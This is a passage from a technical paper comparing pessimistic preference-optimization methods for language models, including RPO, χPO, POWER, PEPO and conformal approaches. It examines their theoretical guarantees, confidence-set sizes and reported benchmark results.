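This objection is too strong when applied to the algorithm, because RPO's imitation loss can be computed from the trained model's own probabilities and a sample from the baseline, and the recorded preferred responses are such a sample. The max-min objective likewise requires only the rewards of sampled responses. Sampling adds an error of order $R\iota/\sqrt N$, or about 0.02 for 60,000 comparisons with $R=1$ and $\iota=5$, since the sample average must be accurate for every reward in the class.

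The objection applies more directly to the method of Huang and colleagues, which treats a response as more uncertain the less probable it is under the reference policy. Barla and colleagues give an example with three actions. The second is best, with an average reward of 1.5 against 1 for the others, and it makes up 93% of the data. But the reference policy gives it a probability of only 0.00025, so Huang and colleagues' method treats it as highly uncertain and picks another action. DPO also fails, while PEPO, Barla and colleagues' own ensemble method, succeeds.

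They did not run RPO on this problem, but we can work out what the safety bound would imply. The KL divergence of the data distribution from the reference policy is about 7.7, so at their $\beta$ of 0.001, using the data distribution as the baseline adds at most 0.008 to the shortfall, which is small compared with the reward difference of 0.5.

The KL term is a more serious problem for real language models. With 60,000 comparisons, the theoretical $\beta$ is about 0.004, so the term is at most 0.04 for a baseline with a divergence of 10 from the reference policy, and at most 0.41 for one with a divergence of 100. The designer can't compute this divergence without the baseline's probabilities. The average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the preferred responses is an upper bound on the divergence, but it can be in the hundreds for long responses.

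The proof also requires the policy class to contain the baseline. If the baseline is the best responses of a much larger model, a model with 7 billion parameters probably cannot reproduce it. The bound then applies only to the closest policy the model can represent, and the coverage term returns because that policy scores higher or lower than the baseline under most rewards.

Experiments on UltraFeedback don't establish whether the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline. Barla and colleagues report how often trained models beat the model they started from on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

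| Starting model | PEPO | Huang and colleagues' method | DPO with an imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

DPO with an imitation loss comes last, but it clearly improves on the starting model. The results do not establish that the unknown data distribution causes the difference, because the methods also differ in other ways. The guarantee with this baseline concerns the preferred responses, and the experiment did not compare those with the trained models' responses.

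To be certain that the baseline meets the conditions, a designer can train the model to imitate the data and use the result as both baseline and reference policy. The policy class then contains the baseline, the designer can sample from the baseline freely, and its KL divergence from the reference is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest imitation when no baseline is available, and Liu and colleagues also allow the initial model's responses as a baseline. With an imitation baseline, the guarantee compares the learned policy only with the imitation-trained model, whose responses may be considerably worse than those it was trained on.

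## Do methods that avoid the search for a worst reward keep more of the guarantee?

Two methods from 2024 train a policy with a single loss like DPO's and still have a pessimism guarantee. Huang and colleagues built χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), which drops the adversarial reward and penalizes departures from the reference policy more heavily. Rashidinejad and Tian built POWER, which starts from a max-min problem and removes the inner minimization. They also gave an example where χPO fails and POWER succeeds.

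### A penalty that grows with uncertainty

The chi-squared divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{M(\pi)-1}{2},$$

where $M(\pi)$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. Suppose the reference policy generates both responses in each pair and serves as the baseline, and the reward class allows any reward. Then this divergence is exactly $C^2$, the square of Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. A reward with a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on the pairs can therefore misjudge the policy's relative value by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}}$.

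KL divergence has no such relation to the error. The table is for a policy that always gives the same response, with $\varepsilon$ and both penalty weights set to 0.01. The reference policy gives that response with probability $q$.

| $q$ | Largest possible error | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.069 | 5.0 |

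The KL penalty falls behind as the response becomes rarer, while the chi-squared penalty soon subtracts far more than the error could justify.

The same excess appears in the penalized max-min problem. When the fit term in that problem is quadratic, the worst reward lowers a policy's score by $C^2\kappa^2\eta/4$, which is a chi-squared penalty with weight $\beta=\kappa^2\eta/4$. So chi-squared regularization replaces the inner search with a formula, but the formula assumes an unrestricted reward class.

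### One changed line in DPO

DPO recovers a reward from the policy that is optimal for it. With a pure chi-squared penalty this can fail, because the optimal policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero. χPO therefore uses the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$r(x,a)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right)+\text{a term that depends only on }x,\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

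χPO replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with $\phi$ and clips the resulting reward differences at $\pm2R$. The KL term is needed only to make this substitution possible. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any KL weight that is a positive fraction of the chi-squared weight.

The new link limits how far the policy can move. At $\beta=0.1$, KL regularization allows probability ratios of about 22,000, and the chi-squared term lowers that limit to about 11, up to a constant.

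The proof treats $\hat r=\beta\,\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward that χPO has learned. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes the regularized objective under this reward over all policies, simply because the divergence is convex. No minimax theorem is involved, so neither the reward class nor the policy class has to be convex. If $\hat r$ has a typical error of $\varepsilon_N$ on the pairs, and $C$ and $\hat C$ are the coefficients of the comparator and the learned policy, then

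$$\text{gap}\;\le\;C\varepsilon_N+\beta\big[C^2+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\big(\hat C\varepsilon_N-\beta\hat C^2\big).$$

The last bracket is at most $\varepsilon_N^2/(4\beta)$, even if the data cover the learned policy poorly. A KL penalty alone would not cancel $\hat C\varepsilon_N$, because $\hat C$ can grow exponentially with the divergence. If the comparator is the reference policy, the other terms vanish, so the learned policy falls short of it by at most $\varepsilon_N^2/(4\beta)$.

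Huang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states the result in terms of $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator satisfies, up to constants,

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon_N\sqrt{M(\pi_c)}+\beta M(\pi_c)+\frac{\varepsilon_N^2}{\beta},\qquad \varepsilon_N=V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $V$ bounds the reward differences those policies imply. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon_N/\sqrt{M(\pi_c)}$ gives a bound of order $\varepsilon_N\sqrt{M(\pi_c)}$. If $M$ is unknown, setting $\beta=\varepsilon_N$ gives a bound of order $\varepsilon_NM(\pi_c)$. Because $M=1+2C^2$ in the setting above, the bound then grows with $C^2$ instead of $C$, the same change that occurs with the log-loss penalty.

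Huang and colleagues also prove that one value of $\beta$ achieves the better bound against every comparator. They tune $\beta$ for the policy with the largest true reward minus its own tuned bound. Any other comparator has a smaller difference, so its bound holds too. The same argument applies to $\eta$ in the penalized max-min problem. These values of $\beta$ and $\eta$ depend on the unknown true reward, though, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose them from data.

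The factor $e^{2R}$, like the $(1+e^R)^2$ in Liu and colleagues' bound, appears to be loose. True reward differences never exceed $R$ and clipped ones never exceed $2R$. The logistic curve still rises by about $e^{-R}$ between $R$ and $2R$, which suggests a factor of order $e^R$. Learning from preference labels alone entails some exponential dependence on $R$. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by also giving the learner accurate ratings of how much better the preferred response is.

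For language models, the size of $M$ is a bigger problem. It is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a comparator with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference policy has $M\ge22{,}000$. With $\varepsilon_N=0.025$, roughly what a million comparisons give at $R=1$ in the earlier examples, the tuned bound is then at least 3.7, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At that $\varepsilon_N$, only comparators with a divergence below about 7 can get a meaningful bound. The exact method's $C$ can stay small even for distant policies if rewards depend on a few features. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not appear able to achieve such tighter coefficients.

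### What KL cannot do at any weight

χPO and DPO also behave differently on the example where RPO failed. When the data contain neither of the example's two rare responses, the learner may fit a reward that overrates one of them. With a million comparisons and $\beta=0.001$, DPO then gives the overrated response almost all the probability, while χPO gives it about 0.00025.

A larger $\beta$ protects DPO here but lowers reward on the construction's second prompt, where the loss is at least $\log 2/(16\log N)$. This lower bound stays above 0.001 until $N$ exceeds $10^{18}$. χPO's bound for the same problem shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt N$.

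### POWER keeps the adversary and drops the reference policy

POWER replaces the KL penalty in the penalized max-min problem with a bonus for weighted entropy:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\big[G_r(\pi)+\beta H_w(\pi)\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},\qquad H_w(\pi)=-\mathbb E_x\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Ordinary entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Rashidinejad and Tian weight each response by the inverse of its length, $w(y)=1/|y|$, so that long responses do not dominate. They then reverse the order of the two problems, as RPO does, and substitute the optimal policy for the reward. With the preferred responses $y^+$ as the baseline and $y^-$ for the rejected ones, the loss for one comparison is

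$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi(y^-)}{|y^-|}+\frac1{|y^+|}-\frac1{|y^-|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|}.$$

This reduction is not quite exact because the derivation drops the average weight of the policy's own responses, treating it as independent of the reward. It is independent only when all weights are equal. For responses of about 100 tokens, the dropped average is about 0.01, so omitting it probably matters little in practice.

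The theorem concerns the original max-min policy. With $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and $\eta$ of order $\iota/((1+e^R)^2\sqrt N)$,

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac{(C^2+1)(1+e^R)^2\,\iota+\log(L|\mathcal V|)}{\sqrt N},$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. The first term matches Liu and colleagues' bound, and the second replaces their KL term. For 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and 60,000 comparisons, the new term is 0.07. Liu and colleagues' term would be 2.8 for the earlier single-response comparator with a divergence of 693.

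The change also helps with safety. The entropy term adds at most the same 0.07 to the shortfall relative to the baseline, and a designer can calculate this bound without knowing the baseline's probabilities.

### One unlucky comparison

Rashidinejad and Tian argue that staying close to the initial model does not make a learner pessimistic enough. Their example for χPO has three responses with true rewards 1, 1 and 0. The initial model gives them probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Nearly all comparisons are between the two good responses, and each comparison has only a $1/N$ chance of being between the first response and the poor one.

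With probability at least 10%, the poor response appears in exactly one comparison and wins it. The policy class limits how much probabilities can differ, and an oracle gives the learner the correct parameters of both good responses. The learner sets only the third parameter, and its only evidence is one misleading label. For any $\beta$ up to 1/3, χPO raises that parameter to its maximum and returns the uniform policy, which lowers the expected reward from 0.84 to 0.67. DPO and its variants IPO and SimPO fail on this problem or on a similar one with the same data.

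The example breaks two assumptions of the χPO theorem. Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge the first and say that their result does not contradict the theorem. Huang and colleagues also assume that the reference policy generated the compared responses. Under that assumption, about 26% of the comparisons would be between the poor response and a good one, so a single label could not decide the outcome.

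The second assumption is that the policy class contains the optimal policy for χPO's regularized objective. At $\beta=1/3$ that policy gives the poor response a probability of 2.4%, but no policy in the example's class gives it less than 15.5%. The initial policy is the best in the class, so the assumption fails at every $\beta$.

This result depends on the source of the data. With enough comparisons drawn from the reference policy, χPO would keep the initial policy even within the restricted class. Enlarging the class without changing the data would let χPO move even more probability to the poor response. Barla and colleagues' three-action example relies on the same mismatch between the data and the reference policy.

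The theorem therefore still holds, but the objection limits where it applies, since developers often train on responses from other models. The February 2025 version of Huang and colleagues' paper keeps the assumption and does not address the example. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO to handle private and corrupted labels. In their analysis of DPO, Viano and colleagues measure coverage against the policy that generated the data, which they treat as separate from the reference policy. Measuring a chi-squared penalty against the generating policy would require that policy's probabilities, which a developer often lacks.

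POWER's imitation term lets it find the best policy in this example as long as $\eta$ exceeds roughly $6/N$. Raising the probability of the poor response lowers that of the preferred responses in all the other comparisons, which outweighs the effect of the single label. RPO has a similar term, and Rashidinejad and Tian do not list RPO among the methods that fail here.

POWER has the opposite weakness. In Huang and colleagues' example with two rare responses, the reward class is not convex, and its two rewards have the same imitation loss. If the reversed problem selects the wrong reward at $\beta=0.1$, POWER gives the overrated response 99% probability, which the max-min policy would avoid.

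Both methods fail on a mirror image of the single-sample example. The only good response has a probability of 0.58 under the initial policy, appears in one comparison and loses it. χPO, DPO, RPO and POWER all return the uniform policy, which lowers the expected reward by 0.24. POWER's guarantee does not rule this out, because the preferred responses it uses as a baseline are almost all poor.

POWER-DL adds "dynamic labels" to deal with this case. During training, each label drifts toward the model's current preference between the two responses. The drift removes a rare pair's gradient before the pair has changed the model much, whereas a frequent pair changes the model first. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a model with one parameter per response. They leave a joint analysis with the POWER theorem to future work, so POWER-DL as a whole has no performance guarantee.

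### What each method still has to get right

| | Penalized max-min | χPO | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex reward class | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to reverse the order |
| Optimization | A worst reward for every policy update | One fit | One fit |
| Source of the pairs | Any fixed distribution | The reference policy | Any fixed distribution |
| Untuned bound grows with | $C^2+1$ | $M$ | $C^2+1$ |
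| Needed to set the weight | Reward range, class size | Reward range, class size, $V$ | Reward range, class size |

χPO avoids the inner search but is still sensitive to training error. If its average log-loss is $\alpha$ above the minimum, $\varepsilon_N^2$ grows by about $\kappa^2\alpha$, so an error of a given size wastes about as many comparisons as it does in the inner search. But χPO's error comes from one ordinary fit, which a developer can check on held-out comparisons, and this error does not bias the choice toward policies whose worst reward is hard to find.

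Huang and colleagues also analyze a two-stage version that fits a reward model first and then trains the policy with the chi-squared penalty. An error in the second stage adds directly to the gap, without the division by a small $\eta$ that magnifies inner errors. This version also removes $V$ from the bound.

All three methods depend on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which may be circular, the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough to find it. They construct two problems in which the coverage ratio is at most 2, yet at any sample size, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them.

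### The 2024 experiments and later comparisons

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. With standard settings ($\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes at the same $\beta$, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With $\beta=0.005$ and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO won only 0.5%. These results support the claim that χPO resists overoptimization better, but its gain over well-tuned DPO was negligible.

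Rashidinejad and Tian compared the methods on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, in two setups with existing pairs and two with pairs sampled from the initial model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Source of pairs | Prompts | DPO | χPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | HelpSteer2 | 18.5% | 11.1% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
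| Existing data | UltraFeedback | 22.5% | 13.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Initial model | HelpSteer2 | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Initial model | UltraFeedback | 44.2% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

χPO trails DPO badly on existing data and matches or slightly beats it on pairs from the initial model, as the dispute over its assumptions would predict. The setups also use different starting models, so the source of the pairs may not be the whole explanation. POWER's lead over DPO is hard to attribute to pessimism, because SimPO also averages log-probabilities over the response length and does about as well as POWER in two of the four setups.

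On existing UltraFeedback pairs, Rashidinejad and Tian also found that χPO did worse than DPO with an imitation loss, which won 19.1%. In their 2026 tests on UltraFeedback, Barla and colleagues found that χPO did better than DPO with an imitation loss for both of their models.

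## How large should the confidence set be, and can anyone compute it?

The exact method has one setting, the slack $\zeta = c_1\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$. Zhan and colleagues call $c_1$ a universal constant but don't give its value. The bracketing number $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and useful bounds on it exist for simple classes but not for large neural networks.

The constant $c_1$ is the smaller problem, since it can be 1 if the slack includes one extra nat (the unit of log-likelihood when logarithms are natural). The proof compares the likelihood of $r^*$ with that of each bracket's upper function. For any pair, an upper function's values for the two possible labels add up to at most $1+1/N$, so over $N$ comparisons the expected likelihood ratio is at most $(1+1/N)^N$, which is below $e$. By Markov's inequality, a slack of $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)+1$ is therefore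 enough.

If $\zeta$ is too small, the set may exclude $r^*$, in which case the proofs of validity and of safety relative to the baseline fail. At $\zeta=0$, the set contains only the best-fitting reward, so the learner is greedy.

If $\zeta$ is too large, the lower bound is still valid but looser. The lemma behind the error rate bounds the squared error in preference probabilities by a multiple of $(\zeta+\log(\mathcal N/\delta))/N$, so making $\zeta$ four times too large at most doubles the bound on the gap. It therefore makes sense to err on the large side, as long as the excess is moderate.

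### 60,000 comparisons and 4,096 features

With $N=60{,}000$ labels, about the size of UltraFeedback, a constant reward has a log-likelihood of $-60{,}000\log 2\approx-41{,}600$, because it gives every label a probability of ½. No reward can have a log-likelihood above zero, so the constant reward fits at most 41,600 nats worse than the best reward, whatever the labels are.

Now let the reward be linear in 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhan and colleagues bound $\log\mathcal N$ for $d$ features by a multiple of $d\log N$, plus smaller terms. With the constant set to 1 and the smaller terms ignored,

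$$\zeta\approx 4{,}096\times\log 60{,}000\approx 45{,}000.$$

This is more than 41,600, so the confidence set contains the constant reward. Under that reward every policy has a relative value of zero, so no policy's worst case can be above zero. The baseline's worst case is zero, so returning the baseline is optimal. The guarantee holds, but the learner may do no better than the baseline even with 60,000 labels.

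More data would eventually exclude the constant reward, but slowly, because people's choices are too noisy for even the best reward to predict perfectly. If the best reward's average log-loss is 0.1 below the constant reward's 0.693, it takes about 540,000 comparisons to exclude the constant reward from the set.

Most of this slack is unnecessary for a linear reward. By Wilks's theorem, in large samples, twice the log-likelihood difference between the best fit and the truth roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. A confidence set with a slack of about 2,100 nats would therefore contain $r^*$ with 95% probability, so the formula's slack is about 20 times larger than necessary. With the smaller slack, the set excludes the constant reward if the best fit's log-likelihood is higher by more than 0.035 nats per comparison.

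Even this set is wide. Its rewards can differ from the best fit by about 0.5 on a typical pair, so with a reward range of 1 and $C=1$, a policy's worst-case value can be about 0.5 below its estimated value. There are only about 15 comparisons per feature, and a much smaller slack would exclude $r^*$.

Wilks's theorem doesn't help with a neural network that has more weights than there are comparisons. If we count 7 billion weights the way we counted features, $\zeta$ is about 77 billion nats, and the set contains practically every reward in the class.

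### The penalty weight contains the same unknowns

Zhan and colleagues give no value for the multiplier in their Lagrangian version. Liu and colleagues give a formula for their weight $\eta$, but it depends on both $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ and the reward range $R$. The table uses this formula with 60,000 comparisons.

| Reward class | $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ | $\eta$ for $R=1$ | $\eta$ for $R=5$ |
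|---|---|---|---|
| Small class, $\iota=5$ | 25 | 0.007 | 0.000004 |
| Linear, 4,096 features | 45,000 | 0.31 | 0.0002 |
| Network, 7 billion weights | 77 billion | 400 | 0.25 |

The numerical examples in earlier sections used $\iota=5$. The linear class has $\iota\approx212$, which makes those bounds 42 times larger. Restoring the original bounds would take about 1,800 times as many comparisons.

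Details of the proof also change the prescribed weight. The theorem measures the class at a finer resolution than $1/N$, which raises the two values for the linear class to 0.35 and 0.00024. The loose bound on the slope of the logistic curve has a much larger effect. Using the correct smallest slope raises the weights in the table's linear row to 0.83 and 0.028. At $R=5$, the new weight is about 150 times the one in the table, on the same data.

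These weights lead to very different behavior. For linear rewards and small reward differences, the penalty subtracts about $2\eta C^2$ from a policy's estimated relative value. For the linear row, that is $0.6\,C^2$ at $R=1$, enough to rule out most policies, and $0.0004\,C^2$ at $R=5$, which makes the policy choice nearly greedy. RPO multiplies its imitation loss by $\eta\beta$. With the prescribed $\beta=1/\sqrt N\approx0.004$, this coefficient is 0.0013 at $R=1$ and 0.0000008 at $R=5$.

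A penalty doesn't remove the unknowns, because setting its weight, like setting the slack, requires knowing how much worse the true reward might fit than the best-fitting reward. In the penalized bound, that amount appears in the term $\iota^2/(\eta N)$, and the prescribed $\eta$ balances this term against the coverage term. A wrong $\eta$ does less damage than a slack that is too small, since every positive weight gives a valid lower bound after a correction of $\zeta/(\eta N)$. But that correction is 2.4 at $R=1$ and about 3,900 at $R=5$, so the bound isn't worth reporting as a number.

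Subtracting an explicit uncertainty term from each policy's value requires even more information. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze such a rule for data with numerical rewards. The learner maximizes

$$\text{estimated value of }\pi\;-\;\varepsilon_N\sqrt{K(\pi)-1},$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ bounds the typical error of the reward estimate and $K(\pi)$ is the average of one over the probability that the data-collecting policy gives to $\pi$'s response. The loss relative to the best policy is at most $2\varepsilon_N\sqrt{K(\pi^*)-1}$. As with the similar rule that Jiang and Xie analyze, the learner must know every policy's coverage, which here depends on the data-collecting policy's probabilities. The learner must also know $\varepsilon_N$.

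The learner may also need to know in advance how badly the reward class fits the true reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues give a formula for $\varepsilon_N$ when the class is finite. Suppose rewards have size at most 1, the noise variance is 0.25, the data contain one response to each of 60,000 prompts, and $\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)=25$. If the class contains the true reward, $\varepsilon_N$ is 0.11. If it doesn't, the worst-case allowance for misfit raises $\varepsilon_N$ to 2.8, which is larger than any possible difference in reward. Preference data avoid part of this problem because comparing responses to the same prompt removes errors that depend only on the prompt.

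### Taking the radius from the data

A held-out sample makes the slack computable without knowing the size of the class. The method, called universal inference, fits a reward $\hat r$ on half of the comparisons, then keeps every reward whose log-likelihood on the other half is at least that of $\hat r$ minus $\log(1/\delta)$. Because $\hat r$ is fixed given the first half, the likelihood-ratio argument needs no sum over the class, and $r^*$ is in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, the slack is 3 nats for any reward class that contains $r^*$. In the linear example, the constant reward is excluded once the log-likelihood of $\hat r$ is higher by 0.0001 nats per held-out comparison.

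The size of the class still affects how tight the set is. A network that can memorize labels can fit the held-out half perfectly while giving very low rewards to responses outside the data. Such rewards fit better than $r^*$, so any set that admits every reward fitting at least as well as $r^*$ must contain them. The learner needs a more restrictive reward class, because no choice of radius can exclude these rewards and still guarantee that $r^*$ is in the set.

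Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use the data to determine the shape of the confidence set. For each prompt, they draw a graph that connects compared responses and weight each connection by the number of comparisons. A response with few or indirect connections to the others gets a wide interval around its estimated reward. The learner then applies a pointwise penalty by subtracting the interval's half-width from that estimate.

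The formula that sets the scale of the intervals still contains unknowns. The squared radius is $c\,\kappa^2(A+\log(1/\delta))$, where $A$ is the number of responses and $c$ is an unspecified constant. For two responses compared 100 times, with $c=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the half-width is 0.57 at $R=1$ and 17 at $R=5$. Both exceed the largest possible centered reward, $R/2$. The theorem also requires the comparisons to connect all of a prompt's responses, whereas a typical language-model data set has only one or a few pairs per prompt. In their language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues replace the interval with an ambiguity score and set its weight by hand.

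### PEPO: the minimum over separately trained policies

PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, has no confidence radius. It splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains one policy $\tilde\pi^\ell$ on each, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\tilde\pi^\ell(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\tilde\pi^\ell(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right]+\lambda^\ell\right)$$

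for a comparison that $a$ won against $b$. This is the DPO loss with a positive shift $\lambda^\ell$, which reduces the reward difference that the policy needs to explain the label.

Each policy implies a reward, $\beta\log(\tilde\pi^\ell/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Comparisons don't determine its overall level, so PEPO subtracts the average implied reward of the responses recorded for that prompt in the other subsets. This amounts to using the data distribution as the baseline, and it requires samples from that distribution but not its probabilities. PEPO then gives each response its lowest centered reward in the ensemble and uses the KL-regularized policy that is optimal for those rewards:

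$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\tilde\pi^\ell(a\mid x)\,e^{-z^\ell(x)},$$

where $z^\ell(x)$ is the average that PEPO subtracted, divided by $\beta$.

The ensemble works because its members make independent errors. Suppose each one underrates a given reward difference with probability at least ¼. All $L$ members then overrate it with probability at most $(3/4)^L$, which shrinks quickly as $L$ grows. For finite numbers of prompts $|\mathcal X|$ and responses $|\mathcal A|$, Barla and colleagues prove that

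$$L=\left\lceil\tfrac72\log\frac{|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

policies are enough for the minimum to be a valid lower bound on the reward of every response relative to the data average. The formula contains no unspecified constant, reward range or coverage coefficient. With 100 prompts, 10 responses and $\delta=0.05$, it gives 43 policies.

With this $L$, the gap in KL-regularized value to any comparator $\pi_c$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

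$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star e^{R}|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},\qquad C^\star=\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_c}\!\left[\frac{\pi_c(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R$. The bound grows with $\sqrt{C^\star}$, the rate that $\chi$PO and the penalized methods reach only with a weight tuned to the comparator's coverage. PEPO reaches it for every comparator at once. A second bound, which shrinks like $1/(\beta N)$, applies when the largest ratio $\pi_c/\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is also moderate.

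In exchange, the amount of data required grows with $|\mathcal A|^2$, while Barla and colleagues calculate that $\chi$PO's requirement grows with $|\mathcal A|$ in the same setting. Each policy also gets only $1/L$ of the data, and the error bound grows in proportion to $L$. This factor is included among the theorem's logarithmic factors, but it is not negligible with 43 policies. Barla and colleagues conclude that $L$ should be the smallest number that keeps the minimum a valid lower bound.

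For a language model, that number is too large to use. With responses of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and 60,000 prompts, the formula gives about 73,000 policies, more than one per comparison. The prescribed shift also fails. It equals the drop in the winner's log-odds that two more losses would cause. If $a$ has won 7 of 10 comparisons with $b$, two more losses would lower its log-odds from 0.85 to 0.34, so $\lambda^\ell$ is 0.51. But if a pair appears only once, the winner has won every time, so its log-odds and the shift are both infinite.

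Sampling adds another cost, because nobody can compute the normalizing constant of $\pi_{\mathrm{out}}$. PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this succeeds within

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\sum_a\min_\ell\tilde\pi^\ell(a\mid x)e^{-z^\ell(x)}}$$

draws. If that sum starts at 1 and agreement shrinks by 1% per token, the limit is about 8 draws for 100 tokens and 69,000 for 1,000 tokens. The proof that the acceptance probability never exceeds 1 also ignores the factor $e^{-z^\ell(x)}$, which can be greater than 1, but dividing by the proposing member's own factor corrects this.

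In their large experiments, Barla and colleagues use a version that the theorem doesn't cover. They take the minimum one token at a time, which avoids rejected responses, and treat $L$ and $\lambda$ as hyperparameters.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how wide future prediction sets must be. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply it to preferences. They train a pilot DPO policy on some of the labeled comparisons and reserve the rest for calibration. Each calibration label's score is the negative log of the probability that the pilot gave it, so less probable labels score higher. For a chosen error level $\gamma$, the threshold is the $\lceil(n_{\mathrm{cal}}+1)(1-\gamma)\rceil$-th lowest score. With 1,500 calibration examples and $\gamma=0.2$, that is the 1,201st lowest.

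For a new pair, the prediction set contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. It may contain one label, both or neither, and it includes the actual label with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The method then turns this set into a set of reward differences. It keeps each difference under which the Bradley–Terry model gives the prediction set a probability of at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$, where $\alpha>\gamma$ is a second error level. If only "$a$ wins" is in the prediction set, the condition is

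$$r(a)-r(b)\ge\log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

If the set contains both labels or neither, every difference is allowed.

The true difference is then in its set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A new label falls outside its prediction set with probability at most $\gamma$ on average, so by Markov's inequality that probability exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$ for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of pairs. The reward set misses the true difference only on those pairs. This guarantee holds at any sample size and doesn't involve a universal constant or the size of the reward class. It requires the Bradley–Terry model to be correct and the new pairs to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, meaning that their order carries no information. If the model's label probabilities are off by $\Delta$ on average, the bound on the probability of a miss rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)$. For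 $\alpha=0.3$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\Delta=0.05$, it rises from 30% to 60%.

The guarantee is an average over pairs, so it is much weaker than it sounds. Let $R=1$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.05$. No response wins with a probability above 73%, so a one-label prediction set is wrong at least 27% of the time. The overall error rate can stay below 5% only if at most 19% of pairs have such a set. For those pairs, the condition above requires a reward difference of at least $\log5\approx1.6$, but no true difference exceeds 1. Every reward set that excludes any reward therefore excludes the true one, and the 30% limit still holds because the other sets allow all rewards.

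Exchangeability also limits how much the sets can help with pessimism. The calibration pairs represent responses like those in the data, but overoptimization concerns the responses that a trained policy starts to produce. LatentCP-DPO also trains its policy to maximize a worst-case expected log-likelihood on additional unlabeled pairs, so its objective, unlike the exact method's, is not a lower bound on the policy's reward.

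Liu, Xu and colleagues bound the loss in KL-regularized value. One term in the bound shrinks like $1/n_{\mathrm{opt}}$ in the number of unlabeled pairs, but another contains $(\gamma/\alpha)^2$ and doesn't shrink. They also prove that for any $\gamma<\alpha/2$, there is a problem in which, after some pilot samples, the loss stays above a positive level with probability at least 1/16, however many unlabeled pairs the learner has. In their simulations, the loss fell as $n_{\mathrm{opt}}$ grew, then leveled off above zero. The coverage coefficient in the upper bound is a maximum over all policies in the class, so the theorem doesn't establish pessimism's main advantage, which is that only the comparator needs good coverage.

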